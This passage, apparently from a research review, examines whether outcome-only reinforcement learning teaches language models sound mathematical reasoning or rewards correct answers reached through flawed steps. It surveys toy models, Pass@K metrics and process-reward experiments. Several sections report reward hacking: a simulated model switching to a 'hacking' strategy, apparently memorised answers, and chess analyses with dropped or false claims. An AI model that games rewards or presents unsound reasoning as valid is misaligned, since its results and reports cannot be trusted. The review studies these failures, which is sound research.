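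Training usually stops well short of the optimum. Under the multiplicative rule, a bonus of 0.01 for sound solutions would lower the flawed share only from 30% to about 29% by the time accuracy reached 99%. But GRPO can magnify such a bonus. If all eight solutions in a group have the correct answer, and five sound ones earn 1.01 while three flawed ones earn 1.00, the standard deviation of the rewards is only about 0.005. Dividing by it gives the sound solutions an advantage of +0.77 and the flawed ones −1.29. Without the bonus, all eight advantages would be zero. GRPO would also magnify a small penalty for length or reward for neat formatting, even if it had nothing to do with soundness.

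Length can matter even without an explicit penalty. GRPO, as defined in DeepSeekMath, averages the update over the tokens of each solution, so a token in a correct 200-token solution gets ten times the weight of a token in a correct 2,000-token solution. This could favour solutions that skip steps. Wen and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this effect because it uses a simplified update without the averaging.

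Developers often add a term to the training objective to keep the model's behaviour stable, but the usual choices don't favour sound reasoning. Xu proves that an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for keeping its outputs varied, removes the abrupt jumps but lowers the reward somewhat. At the optimum with such a bonus, equally rewarded solutions have equal probability, whether or not they are sound. Another common term penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. The optimal probability of each solution is then proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/λ), where r is its reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. Sound solutions and flawed positives have the same r, so this term pulls their ratio back towards its starting value of 7 to 3.

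### Shortcuts that fail on other problems

A real model learns from thousands of problems with a single set of parameters, and a shortcut that works on one may fail on the next. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 earns the full reward, but cancelling the 3s in 13/39 earns nothing. If the model applies a method either everywhere or nowhere, only the method's average reward across the problems matters.

Suppose that sound reasoning always succeeds, a shortcut fails on one problem in ten, and the shortcut starts with 30% of the outputs that use either method. Under the multiplicative rule, that share falls to about 19% by the time outputs that use neither method have dropped from 80% to 1% of the total. If the shortcut fails on half of the problems, its share falls to about 2%. This pressure against the shortcut disappears if the model learns to recognize the problems on which the shortcut works, because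 it can then use the shortcut only on those.

Outcome rewards can also favour a flawed shortcut if it reaches the correct answer more often than an attempt at a sound solution. A completed sound solution always has the correct answer, but on a hard problem the model often fails to complete one. Geodesic simulated a case in which an honest attempt succeeds 80% of the time and a "hacking" strategy always earns the reward. When the model was equally likely to use either strategy at the start, it learned to hack. When hacking was much rarer at the start, the model learned the honest strategy first but switched to hacking if training continued for long enough. In mathematics, guessing a pattern from small cases could act as the hack when an answer is easy to guess but hard to derive.

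### A theorem about learning valid steps

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for a task in which every example depends on the same few tendencies of the model. The input lists, in any order, the arrows of two separate chains of n points each. The model receives a starting point and must find the last point of its chain. It writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and earns a reward of 1 if that end is the correct one. At each step, it can move forward along an arrow, move backward along one, or switch to the other chain.

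Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a Transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) of fixed depth can't solve this task at every chain length if it answers immediately. If it can write intermediate steps, even a single-layer Transformer can earn almost the full reward by following the arrows. But a Transformer that mostly steps backward, and moves back and forth along the right chain for a long time before reaching the end, can earn almost the full reward too, so the outcome reward alone doesn't distinguish the two.

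Training by policy gradient does distinguish them if it includes enough easy examples. If a fixed share of the examples start within a few steps of the end of the chain, training can bring the probability of a forward step as close to 1 as desired, in time proportional to n². The model then follows the arrows on longer examples too. If every example instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes until training has run for a time that grows exponentially with n.

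The proof depends on what happens after a long jump, a move that changes the distance to the end of a chain by two or more. No arrow permits such a move, so it resembles an invalid step in a mathematical solution. After a long jump the model is equally likely to finish on either chain. If h is the chance of at least one long jump and S is the chance of a correct answer without one, the overall chance of a correct answer is

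$$(1-h)S + \tfrac{1}{2}h.$$

Half of the traces with a long jump therefore earn the full reward by luck. In the three-class model, training would reinforce these lucky traces as a separate class. Here it can't separate them from the unlucky ones, because the points have random labels and the same three probabilities (of stepping forward, stepping backward and switching chains) govern every step. An update that rewards a lucky jump also makes unlucky jumps more likely, and on average jumping does worse than following the arrows. When every example is long, an untrained model almost always makes a long jump before it reaches an end. Its answer is then right about half the time whatever the other steps were, so the reward carries almost no information about those steps.

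The starting point still matters, because the theorem assumes that the untrained model is already more likely to take forward steps than backward ones. The theorem also covers only single-layer linear Transformers with several parts held fixed, and only examples that are fairly easy or fairly hard, with none in between. Ran-Milo and colleagues think this last restriction comes from their method of proof, and in their experiments the main effects persisted when they relaxed several of the other restrictions.

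They also tested the prediction about easy examples on a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using systems of arithmetic equations in which the model had to work out one variable from the others. Training only on the hardest level, 15, gave 52.9% accuracy on new level-15 problems. Training on an even mix of levels 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and an even mix of levels 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, although none of those training problems were as hard as the test problems.

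The researchers used a language model to check 100 of the trained model's correct solutions to a version of the task where the relevant variables form a single chain. It classified 98 as following the expected procedure exactly, which is to trace the chain back from the target variable and then calculate forward. The flawed share, around 2%, is far below the figures for competition mathematics, but a wrong step in a chain of sums usually makes the answer wrong, and the task doesn't require proofs.

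These models mostly describe how training changes the balance between behaviours that are possible from the start. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, examine whether training can also build new procedures. They pretrained a Transformer on chains of basic symbol replacements, then rewarded only its final answers. Every replacement follows known rules, so a program can check each step. Researchers could therefore use a setting like this to measure the flawed share without an AI judge.

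### Variety, and the flaws it cannot remove

If shortcuts become less common because they fail on other problems, more varied training problems should help. *Physics of RL*, a post about another toy model, supports this idea. In that model, enough variety can make a general strategy dominant even if it is very rare at first, and the variety required grows roughly as a power of its initial rarity. A reader's comment on the post adds the condition that what the model learns in one environment must transfer to the others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a way to study such effects outside toy models. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a model's traits more common, and the researchers tested it on a range of training pipelines. They focus on misaligned traits, but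 the framework could in principle also track a habit of skipping justifications.

This is encouraging because sound reasoning is a general strategy, but other strategies are general too. *Physics of RL* studies reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn the reward and does that. Guessing from small cases also works on a wide range of contest problems. Variety should therefore be most effective against narrow tricks, such as a memorized answer or a numerical coincidence that depends on the wording of one question.

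Training on varied problems helps least with missing justifications. When a problem asks for the best constant in an inequality, a model that finds the constant but leaves out the proof earns the full reward, and adding thousands of similar problems doesn't change that. A model that divides by x without checking that x isn't zero loses the reward only on the few problems where the check matters. In these toy models, the pressure against a flaw depends on how often it changes the answer, so outcome rewards should remove bad arithmetic much faster than gaps in an argument. Sheng and colleagues found far more logical gaps than miscalculations on IneqMath, which fits this prediction. But models could also have learned to skip steps from the human-written solutions in their earlier training, which often do the same.

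## How the share of flawed solutions changes during training

In the simplified models of training, the flawed share of correct answers can fall, stay level or rise, depending on the update rule and on which kind of solution the language model writes more often at the start. Researchers have also checked the reasoning behind correct answers during real training runs that used only outcome rewards. The reasoning improved in one run, the flawed share stayed near 30% in another, and in a third study the reasoning improved on some problems but not on others.

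### Measuring success over many samples

Much of this research relies on Pass@K and CoT-Pass@K. Suppose a model writes G solutions to a problem, C of them have the correct answer, and D of them have both a correct answer and valid reasoning. Wen and colleagues estimate the two measures as

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1-\frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}, \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1-\frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}.$$

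Each fraction is the chance that K solutions drawn at random from the G are all failures. In the earlier example, two of the eight solutions are sound, one is a flawed positive and five have wrong answers, so C is 3 and D is 2. Of the 70 possible draws of four solutions, five contain no correct answer and 15 contain no sound solution, so Pass@4 is 65/70 and CoT-Pass@4 is 55/70.

| K | Pass@K | CoT-Pass@K |
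|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 25% |
| 2 | 64% | 46% |
| 4 | 93% | 79% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

The two measures are equal at K = 8 because the model wrote at least one sound solution. They differ most on problems where it wrote none. For example, if one of 1,024 solutions reaches the correct answer by luck and none is sound, Pass@1024 is 100% and CoT-Pass@1024 is 0%.

The flawed share is 1 − D/C, which neither measure gives. If training changes the eight solutions to four sound ones, two flawed positives and two wrong answers, CoT-Pass@1 rises from 25% to 50%, but the flawed share is still one in three. A rise in CoT-Pass@K can therefore come entirely from higher accuracy.

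### A run in which the reasoning improved

Wen and colleagues also tracked the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning (D/C) through a whole training run. This is a more demanding measure than the one in their theorem, which is sound solutions as a share of all outputs. They repeated DAPO, a public recipe for GRPO-style training, on the base model Qwen2.5-32B with about 17,000 mathematics problems. The run took over two weeks on 32 GPUs and reached about 44% accuracy on AIME 2024, below the 50% that DAPO's developers had reported. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model checked the reasoning in each solution three times.

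The sound fraction rose from the first training steps. Within 20 steps, or about 320 updates to the model's weights, the share of attempts with both a correct answer and valid reasoning had also risen on AIME 2024 problems, which were not used in training.

However, soundness improved more slowly than accuracy. Wen and colleagues called a training question easy if the untrained model answered it correctly at least once in 64 attempts. After 180 steps, the model answered most easy questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning. On hard questions too, average accuracy rose faster than the average share of correct solutions with sound reasoning. Among questions where accuracy had almost reached 100% after 400 steps, the median share of correct solutions that the judge found flawed was still about 30%.

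More training on the same questions would do little to fix these flaws, because every advantage is zero when all the answers in a group are correct.

As a second test, the researchers trained fresh copies of the base model to imitate traces from different stages of the run. Copies trained on later traces were more accurate, and a copy trained on traces from the finished DAPO model was about as accurate on AIME as that model. Later traces were more useful even among those in which the judge had found errors. Either the flagged traces contained a lot of good reasoning despite their errors, or the judge had wrongly flagged many of them. This test doesn't rely on the judge, but it measures how useful the traces are for reaching correct answers, not whether their reasoning is sound.

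### Whether untrained models catch up

Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K to answer a widely discussed claim that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions already within its reach, but doesn't teach it new ways to reason and narrows the range of problems it can solve. The claim comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts.

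One of their runs, which trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from Omni-MATH, shows both trends.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

These figures count only final answers, so they include answers that are correct by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer about 64% of the time.

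Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with the published DAPO model trained from it. The base model caught up on Pass@K, as Yue's team had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024.

One of the base model's lucky answers shows why the measures differ. The problem concerns rhombuses with corners on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and diagonals that cross at the origin. The task is to find the largest number that is less than the squared diagonal BD² for every such rhombus. The base model wrongly assumed that the rhombus must be a square, for which BD² is 960. It also misplaced a point on the hyperbola, which halved its result to 480, the correct answer.

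The trained model's advantage didn't appear on every benchmark. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the base model could find sound solutions with enough attempts, and on Minerva, which has many physics questions, training brought no improvement. Wen and colleagues also tested a model trained with RLVR from a distilled model, which had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces. In mathematics, RLVR improved single-attempt accuracy but gave no clear lead over the distilled model at large K, even on CoT-Pass@K.

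Yue and colleagues read some of the traces themselves to check for lucky guesses. They took each model's hardest solvable problems, those with an accuracy above zero but below 5%, and inspected every trace with a correct answer. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a sound trace for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six. The base model's count excludes a seventh problem, where skipped steps made the verdict unclear.

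This check shows that base models can find sound solutions to problems they rarely solve. It doesn't measure the share of flawed solutions, because a problem needed only one sound trace to pass, however many flawed ones it had. Six problems are also too few to rank two models. The filter provides some evidence too, since the base model still caught up on the 18 remaining problems. But it removes only blind guesses, so a faulty derivation like the one about the rhombus could pass through it.

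Wen and colleagues manually checked cases where a model had a few correct answers but the judge had found no sound trace, and they agreed with the judge's rejections. This suggests that the judge didn't unfairly reject the base model's traces, but the checks don't rule out that it accepted flawed traces from the trained model, an error that matters most at large K.

Luck matters less in programming, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by chance. The two teams still disagree there. Yue and colleagues found that the untrained models caught up, while Wen and colleagues found that two other trained models kept their lead on recent programming problems. Flawed positives therefore can't fully explain the dispute, and the training recipe and starting model must also matter.

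Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer another explanation for the falling Pass@256. If a model solves a problem on a fraction p of attempts, its Pass@K is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. At p = 1/8, Pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%, so further training on that problem can barely raise it. But the training can concentrate the model's outputs on fewer methods and make it lose the solutions to other problems. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training set. Over the last 15 passes, Pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

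Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during this training, although the model lost the ability to solve a larger number. A falling total can therefore hide real gains. But Chen, Zheng and colleagues checked only final answers, so some of the newly solved problems may be lucky guesses. Chance in sampling also affects which problems count as newly solved, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in 256, without any improvement.

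### A flawed share that stayed flat

Ding and colleagues tracked the share of flawed solutions while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-Math with an outcome reward. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share stayed near 30%. The multiplicative rule predicts this pattern, though one flat curve is weak evidence that real training follows the rule.

*FAPO* also contains a graph in which flawed positives become less common at later "learning stages", and the researchers describe them as stepping stones that a model leaves behind. But the stages reflect how difficult the problems were for one model, not how long it had trained. The team sampled several solutions to each problem from that model and calculated its accuracy on each problem. Problems with low accuracy stood in for early learning and problems with high accuracy for late learning.

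A made-up example with two problems shows why the two kinds of graph can disagree.

| | Accuracy | Flawed positives, as a share of all attempts | Flawed share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, before training | 80% | 8% | 10% |
| Hard problem, before training | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Hard problem, after training | 80% | 40% | 50% |

Suppose that before training, the share of flawed solutions is 50% on a hard problem and 10% on an easier one. Training can raise the model's accuracy on the hard problem to 80% while the flawed share on that problem stays at 50%. Sorting the two problems by their accuracy before training would therefore be misleading, because it makes the flawed share seem to fall from 50% to 10% as the model learns.

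A curve that pools all correct answers can also stay flat while reasoning on individual problems improves. In the example, most correct answers before training come from the easy problem, so the pooled flawed share is 14%. Suppose training leaves the easy problem unchanged, raises accuracy on the hard one to 80% and cuts its flawed share from 50% to 19%. The pooled share is still 14%, because the hard problem now supplies half of the correct answers. If Ding and colleagues pooled their answers, their flat curve could hide this kind of improvement. Wen and colleagues instead calculated the sound fraction for each question and then averaged, which gives every question the same weight. However, a question is included in that average only after the model has answered it correctly at least once.

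### Problems that earn rewards without improving

In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) called a problem hard if the model solved it on fewer than 10% of attempts before training. They called a hard problem "unlearnable" if the model sometimes earned the reward for it during training but still solved it on fewer than 10% of attempts at the end. They trained each model three times and classified a problem as learnable or unlearnable only if all three runs gave the same result.

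| Share of hard problems | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 21.9% | 16.7% |
| Learnable | 25.6% | 31.6% | 14.2% |
| No correct answer during at least one run | 23.5% | 37.7% | 47.2% |
| Runs disagreed | 20.7% | 8.8% | 21.9% |

A shortage of rewards doesn't seem to be why the unlearnable problems lagged behind. They still lagged when the researchers gave every problem exactly one correct and seven wrong solutions per group, reusing old correct solutions where necessary. Sampling 64 solutions at a time didn't help much, nor did training the smallest model directly on correct solutions from a larger one.

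They then tested whether learning from one problem should help with another. Each solution has a gradient, the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters. For 100 problems in each group, they sampled 1,000 solutions per problem from the untrained model, averaged the gradients of the correct ones, and compared these averages between problems using cosine similarity. A value of 1 means training on either problem would move the parameters in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are unrelated. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the easy problems had similarities above 0.7 with one another. The unlearnable problems had much lower similarities, both with the other groups and among themselves.

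Even close variants of an unlearnable problem helped little. One such problem is to find the positive integer x with x(x+1)(x+2)(x+3) + 1 = 379². GPT-5 wrote variants that mostly just replaced 379 with another number, but the gradient similarity was only 0.30.

GPT-5-mini scored the reasoning behind correct answers from 0 to 5. Before training, scores were highest on easy problems and much lower on unlearnable problems than on learnable ones. Scores on learnable problems rose considerably early in training, while many scores on unlearnable problems stayed low, so the gap between the two groups widened.

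A model may learn little from a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning, as one solution that scored 1 shows. In the problem, Jason earns $1 for his first hour of babysitting, $2 for his second and so on up to $6, then the cycle starts again, and the model has to find how much he earns in 39 hours. The model added up the first eight hours and got 22 instead of 24. It then added 11 each for the tenth and eleventh hours to get 44, and multiplied by 3 to get 132. That is the correct answer, but reinforcing these steps wouldn't help with any other problem.

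The judge also sometimes scored solutions too generously. It gave a 3 to a solution about two perfect squares that differ by 99, in which the model accepted −15 and 18 as its two numbers on the false grounds that −15 was larger.

Chen, He and Zhao conclude that the models represent these problems badly from the start, and that reinforcement learning struggles to repair this. The poor reasoning could also result from the problems' difficulty. If a model has no workable method for a problem, its few correct answers will mostly be flukes that it can't repeat. Under either explanation, the outcome reward neither fixes the flawed solutions nor makes them more common, since accuracy on these problems stays below 10%. With longer training, however, the reward on some unlearnable problems suddenly jumped while accuracy on the validation problems fell, as would happen if the model had memorized answers.

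Llama models trained on an extra 20 billion tokens before reinforcement learning had more similar gradients on difficult problems. This suggests that the starting model matters, although the researchers didn't test whether those problems then became learnable. Their results come from models with at most 3 billion parameters, and the 10% threshold is only a convenient cutoff.

### Changes inside a small model

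In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined the internal activity of OLMo-2-1B at 13 points during RLVR. The model's single-attempt accuracy on grade-school problems rose slightly, from 58.0% to 61.3%. Its Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of only three problems on a test of 128.

The researchers planted arithmetic mistakes in solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained simple classifiers called probes to detect the mistakes from the model's activations. They scored the probes by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For this kind of mistake, the score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout training, and the variation was within the margin of error. Another probe distinguished early versions of the model from late ones with a score of 0.93 at the final answer, but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps.

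Bangera and Gupta found that the internal signal of a planted arithmetic mistake stayed about the same across the versions of the model they tested. They conclude that RLVR changes the model's outputs and not its underlying thinking, which is a broader claim than their evidence supports. They didn't measure the share of flawed solutions, and a model could write fewer bad steps without getting any better at representing them internally. The first version they tested had already trained for 200 steps, so they would have missed early changes like those Wen and colleagues saw within 20 steps.

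### Fitting the results together

| Study | Starting model | Problems | Check on the reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO-Math, AIME | 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek judge | Sound fraction rose; about 30% flawed on mastered questions |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO-Math | Qwen3-32B | Flawed share flat near 30% |
| Chen, He and Zhao | Qwen2.5-0.5B | MATH | GPT-5-mini, scores from 0 to 5 | Better on learnable problems, still poor on unlearnable ones |
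| Bangera and Gupta | OLMo-2-1B, instruction-tuned | GSM8K | Probes for planted mistakes | Internal error signal flat; flawed share not measured |

The rising and flat results may differ mainly in their starting points, since both runs used the same collection of training problems and ended with a flawed share of roughly 30%. Ding and colleagues had found flaws in 20–40% of the correct answers that three models, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gave before RLVR. Qwen2.5-Math-7B specializes in mathematics and may have started close to the level that the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B reached only through RLVR. The larger model may also have had more sound methods for RLVR to reinforce. No study has varied size and starting point separately, so this explanation is a guess.

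The similar endpoints could also be a coincidence, because the two judges differ. False alarms could keep either judge's reported share well above zero even if every flaw disappeared.

The unlearnable problems are consistent with both results. Wen and colleagues' figure of 0.7 describes questions that the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time. Chen, He and Zhao define unlearnable problems as those the model still nearly always fails. A single training run can contain both kinds, and the unlearnable problems barely affect an average pooled over all correct answers because they supply so few of them.

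None of these curves can show that the outcome reward caused a change in reasoning. Yue and colleagues note that base models often write badly formatted or nonsensical text when the prompt contains no worked examples. Some of the early rise in soundness could come from learning to write a complete, orderly solution, which a reward for format alone might also teach. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned to write traces in which their judge couldn't find errors. A flat curve is just as hard to interpret, because the flawed share might have risen under a different reward, or fallen if sound steps had earned extra reward.

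## Experiments that reward the steps as well as the answer

Researchers can directly test how an outcome reward affects a model's reasoning by training two copies of the model on the same problems, rewarding one only for correct answers and the other for sound steps as well. Several teams have run such experiments since 2022, but few changed only the reward. Many also gave the model human-written solutions, a fixed format for its steps or feedback from a stronger model, any of which could improve the reasoning by itself.

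### Grade-school problems in 2022

Uesato and colleagues made the first broad comparison, using a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Some versions of the model started from a prompt with five worked examples. Others first learned to imitate human-written solutions to about 7,000 training problems. They counted this as process supervision because the model learns every step, not just the answer.

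Some versions then went through answer-only training as in STaR, with 96 sampled solutions to each problem. Others trained against a reward model that scores a solution after every step. The team built an outcome-trained model, which learned to predict whether the final answer would be correct, and a step-trained one, which learned from 1,560 solutions in which annotators had marked the first major mistake.

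In the test, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. For each method, two annotators checked solutions that reached the correct final answer on 200 problems.

| Training | Solution picked by | Wrong answers | Flawed share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, then answer-only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
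| Imitation, then answer-only | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% | 4.6–19.6% |
| Five examples, then answer-only | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% |
| Five examples, then outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% |
| Imitation, then answer-only | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% | 0.5–6.9% |
| Imitation, then outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% |
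| Imitation, then step-trained reward model | Step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% |

With majority voting, the model that learned from answers alone got almost as many problems right as the one that imitated human solutions, but its flawed share was 19.8%, compared with 11.4% for the imitating model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the imitating model had seen thousands of human solutions and the other had seen five. The team also didn't measure the flawed share before answer-only training began, so training could have raised or lowered it. In a cleaner test, the team added answer-only training to the imitating model, and its flawed share went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference well within chance.

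The low end of each range counts a solution as flawed only if both annotators found an error, and the high end counts it if either did. The range for the 19.8% figure is 7.9% to 31.7%, so both annotators found an error in only a quarter of the solutions where at least one did.

Some of the errors are in the wording of a step rather than its arithmetic. One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The answer-only model correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but explained the second step with the nonsensical statement that "there are 2 days in a day". An outcome reward does not penalize this error because the final answer is correct.

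The most surprising result is that the scores of a reward model trained only on final answers agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a network can recognize a good step more easily than it can work out the answer to check it. If so, training on answer labels can produce something close to a process reward. A lucky solution gets full credit under an answer key, but a network trained on many solutions can give it a low score because similar steps usually led to wrong answers.

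Training against this reward model instead of the answer key cut the flawed share from 12.4% to 5.5% when the model started from only five example solutions. After imitation, the choice of reward made no visible difference, with shares of 3.7%, 3.4% and 3.8%. The benefit for the five-example model also depends on how errors are counted. When an error counts only if both annotators find it, that model's shares are 2.1% with the answer key and 2.6% with the reward model.

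The researchers warned that the reward model's behaviour may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to the right answer. It may not hold for all of mathematics either. On the hardest problems in ProcessBench, about half of the correct answers came from flawed solutions, so answer labels would be much weaker evidence that the steps are sound.

### Chess analysis that a program can check

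Annotators and reward models make mistakes that a program can avoid if the steps have a definite right answer. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used chess puzzles for this reason in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*. Their method, verifiable process supervision, first teaches a model to write in a fixed format by having it imitate 10,000 synthetic analyses, each comparing three candidate moves. For each move, the analysis states facts such as whether the move captures a piece or gives check, predicts how play would continue, and estimates the player's chance of winning. Stockfish, a strong open-source chess engine, supplied the correct values.

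The team then trained one copy of each model with a reward for the chosen move alone and another copy with an added reward for accurate claims. The move reward was the estimated chance of winning after that move, so good moves that weren't the best earned partial credit. The claim reward gave more weight to the kinds of claim the model still got wrong most often.

| Model | Training | Best move found | Average error in win chance | Consistency |
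|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation only | 21.2% | 31 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Then reward for the move | 53.4% | 45 points | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Then reward for move and claims | 53.6% | 22 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation only | 21.5% | 35 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Then reward for the move | 54.1% | 73 points | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Then reward for move and claims | 54.5% | 29 points | 98.5% |

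An analysis counts as consistent here if its final choice is the move it gave the highest chance of winning, even if all of its estimates are wrong.

These figures cover all positions, not just those where the model found the best move, so they don't directly give a flawed share. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, they are extreme enough to show its possible range. After training on moves alone, the model found the best move in 54.1% of positions, but its analysis was consistent in only 31.2%. Even if every consistent analysis led to the best move, the model found the best move without a consistent analysis in 22.9% of positions, so the flawed share was at least 42% of correct moves. Before this training, the share was at most 10%, because only 2.2% of all analyses were inconsistent. With rewards for claims, it was at most 3%.

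This is the strongest evidence so far that an outcome reward can make the reasoning behind correct answers worse. Both copies started from the same checkpoint, and the measurement doesn't depend on an AI judge.

It is less clear that the models had begun to contradict themselves. Kim and colleagues conclude that nearly 70% of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's predictions contradict its own analysis, but their scoring counts a missing estimate as an error of 100 points, and the outcome-trained models often left estimates out or gave nearly the same one for every move. If the estimates that R1-Distill-Llama-8B did write were as accurate as before, omitting 59% of the required estimates would account for the whole rise in its average error from 35 to 73 points. The smaller Qwen3-4B scored zero for consistency and had an average error of 100 points, which suggests that it had stopped writing usable estimates.

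Dropping the estimates makes sense under a reward for moves, because they are hard to get right and the model could evidently choose good moves without them. But dropping them leaves a gap in the justification, like a missing step in a proof. Some traces also contained serious errors. In one, the outcome-trained Qwen3-8B chose a checking move and claimed a forced mate in ten with a winning chance above 99.99%, when no such mate existed.

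Outcome training did not make every kind of claim less accurate. Qwen3-8B became much better at saying whether a move gives check, with accuracy rising from 65% to 94%, while its accuracy on captures fell from 40% to 22%. Noticing checks is useful in tactical puzzles, which may explain the improvement, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B got worse on both checks and captures.

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison on GSM8K with Qwen3-0.6B. Here the program checked whether each written calculation was correct and whether the final answer matched the trace's conclusion.

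| Training | Correct answers | Correct calculations | Answer matches the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Then outcome reward | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Then outcome and step rewards | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, outcome training degrades both arithmetic and consistency on mathematics. In the main results, however, only consistency fell, while arithmetic improved slightly. Arithmetic fell from 66.9% to 61.8% in an additional test with the base version of the model.

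Each step reward mainly improved what it measured, but also raised the other measure somewhat. Rewarding only the match between answer and trace raised the share of correct calculations to 86.3%. A model that adds two numbers correctly when it should have multiplied them still gets full credit for its arithmetic, so the 90.5% isn't the share of valid steps.

Outcome training might have damaged the reasoning only because the models were abandoning a format they had just learned in the imitation stage. To test this, the team also trained models on moves alone without teaching them the format, and compared them with step-rewarded models of equal accuracy. Three AI judges gave the outcome-only traces an average of 2.6 out of 5 for Qwen3-8B and 2.3 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, against 3.4 and 3.3 with step rewards. The judges scored clarity, completeness, fluency and relevance, but not the accuracy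 of the numbers. A model that has learned to write orderly comparisons full of specific figures would probably score well even if the figures were inaccurate.

### Rubrics for competition problems

Most mathematical solutions include claims that a chess engine or calculator couldn't check. For competition problems, Mang and colleagues used rubrics, which list what a sound solution must contain. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem, and any valid method can earn full marks. The criteria target the six kinds of flaw in the team's taxonomy. For example, a solution may have to check that a divisor isn't zero or show that it has found all the answers.

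Gemini then scored a large set of solutions against the rubrics, and the team trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the scores. They used this rubric reward model to train Qwen3-4B-Base. They also trained a comparison model from the same starting point, with the same problems and training settings, but with an outcome reward.

Among solutions with correct answers, 98.2% of those that scored 0 on the rubric were flawed, but so were 17.6% of those that scored 10. Training on the rubric score can't remove the flaws in the second group, because those solutions already get full marks.

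On AIME 2024, rubric training raised Verified Pass@1024 from 26.7% to 62.6%. This is equivalent to finding at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts for about 19 of the 30 problems, up from 8. Ordinary Pass@1024, which checks only the final answer, rose from 57.9% to 83.9%, so much of the gain came from reaching correct answers to more problems. The gap between the two measures narrowed by about 10 percentage points.

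Gemini's verdicts also showed a change in the kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 |

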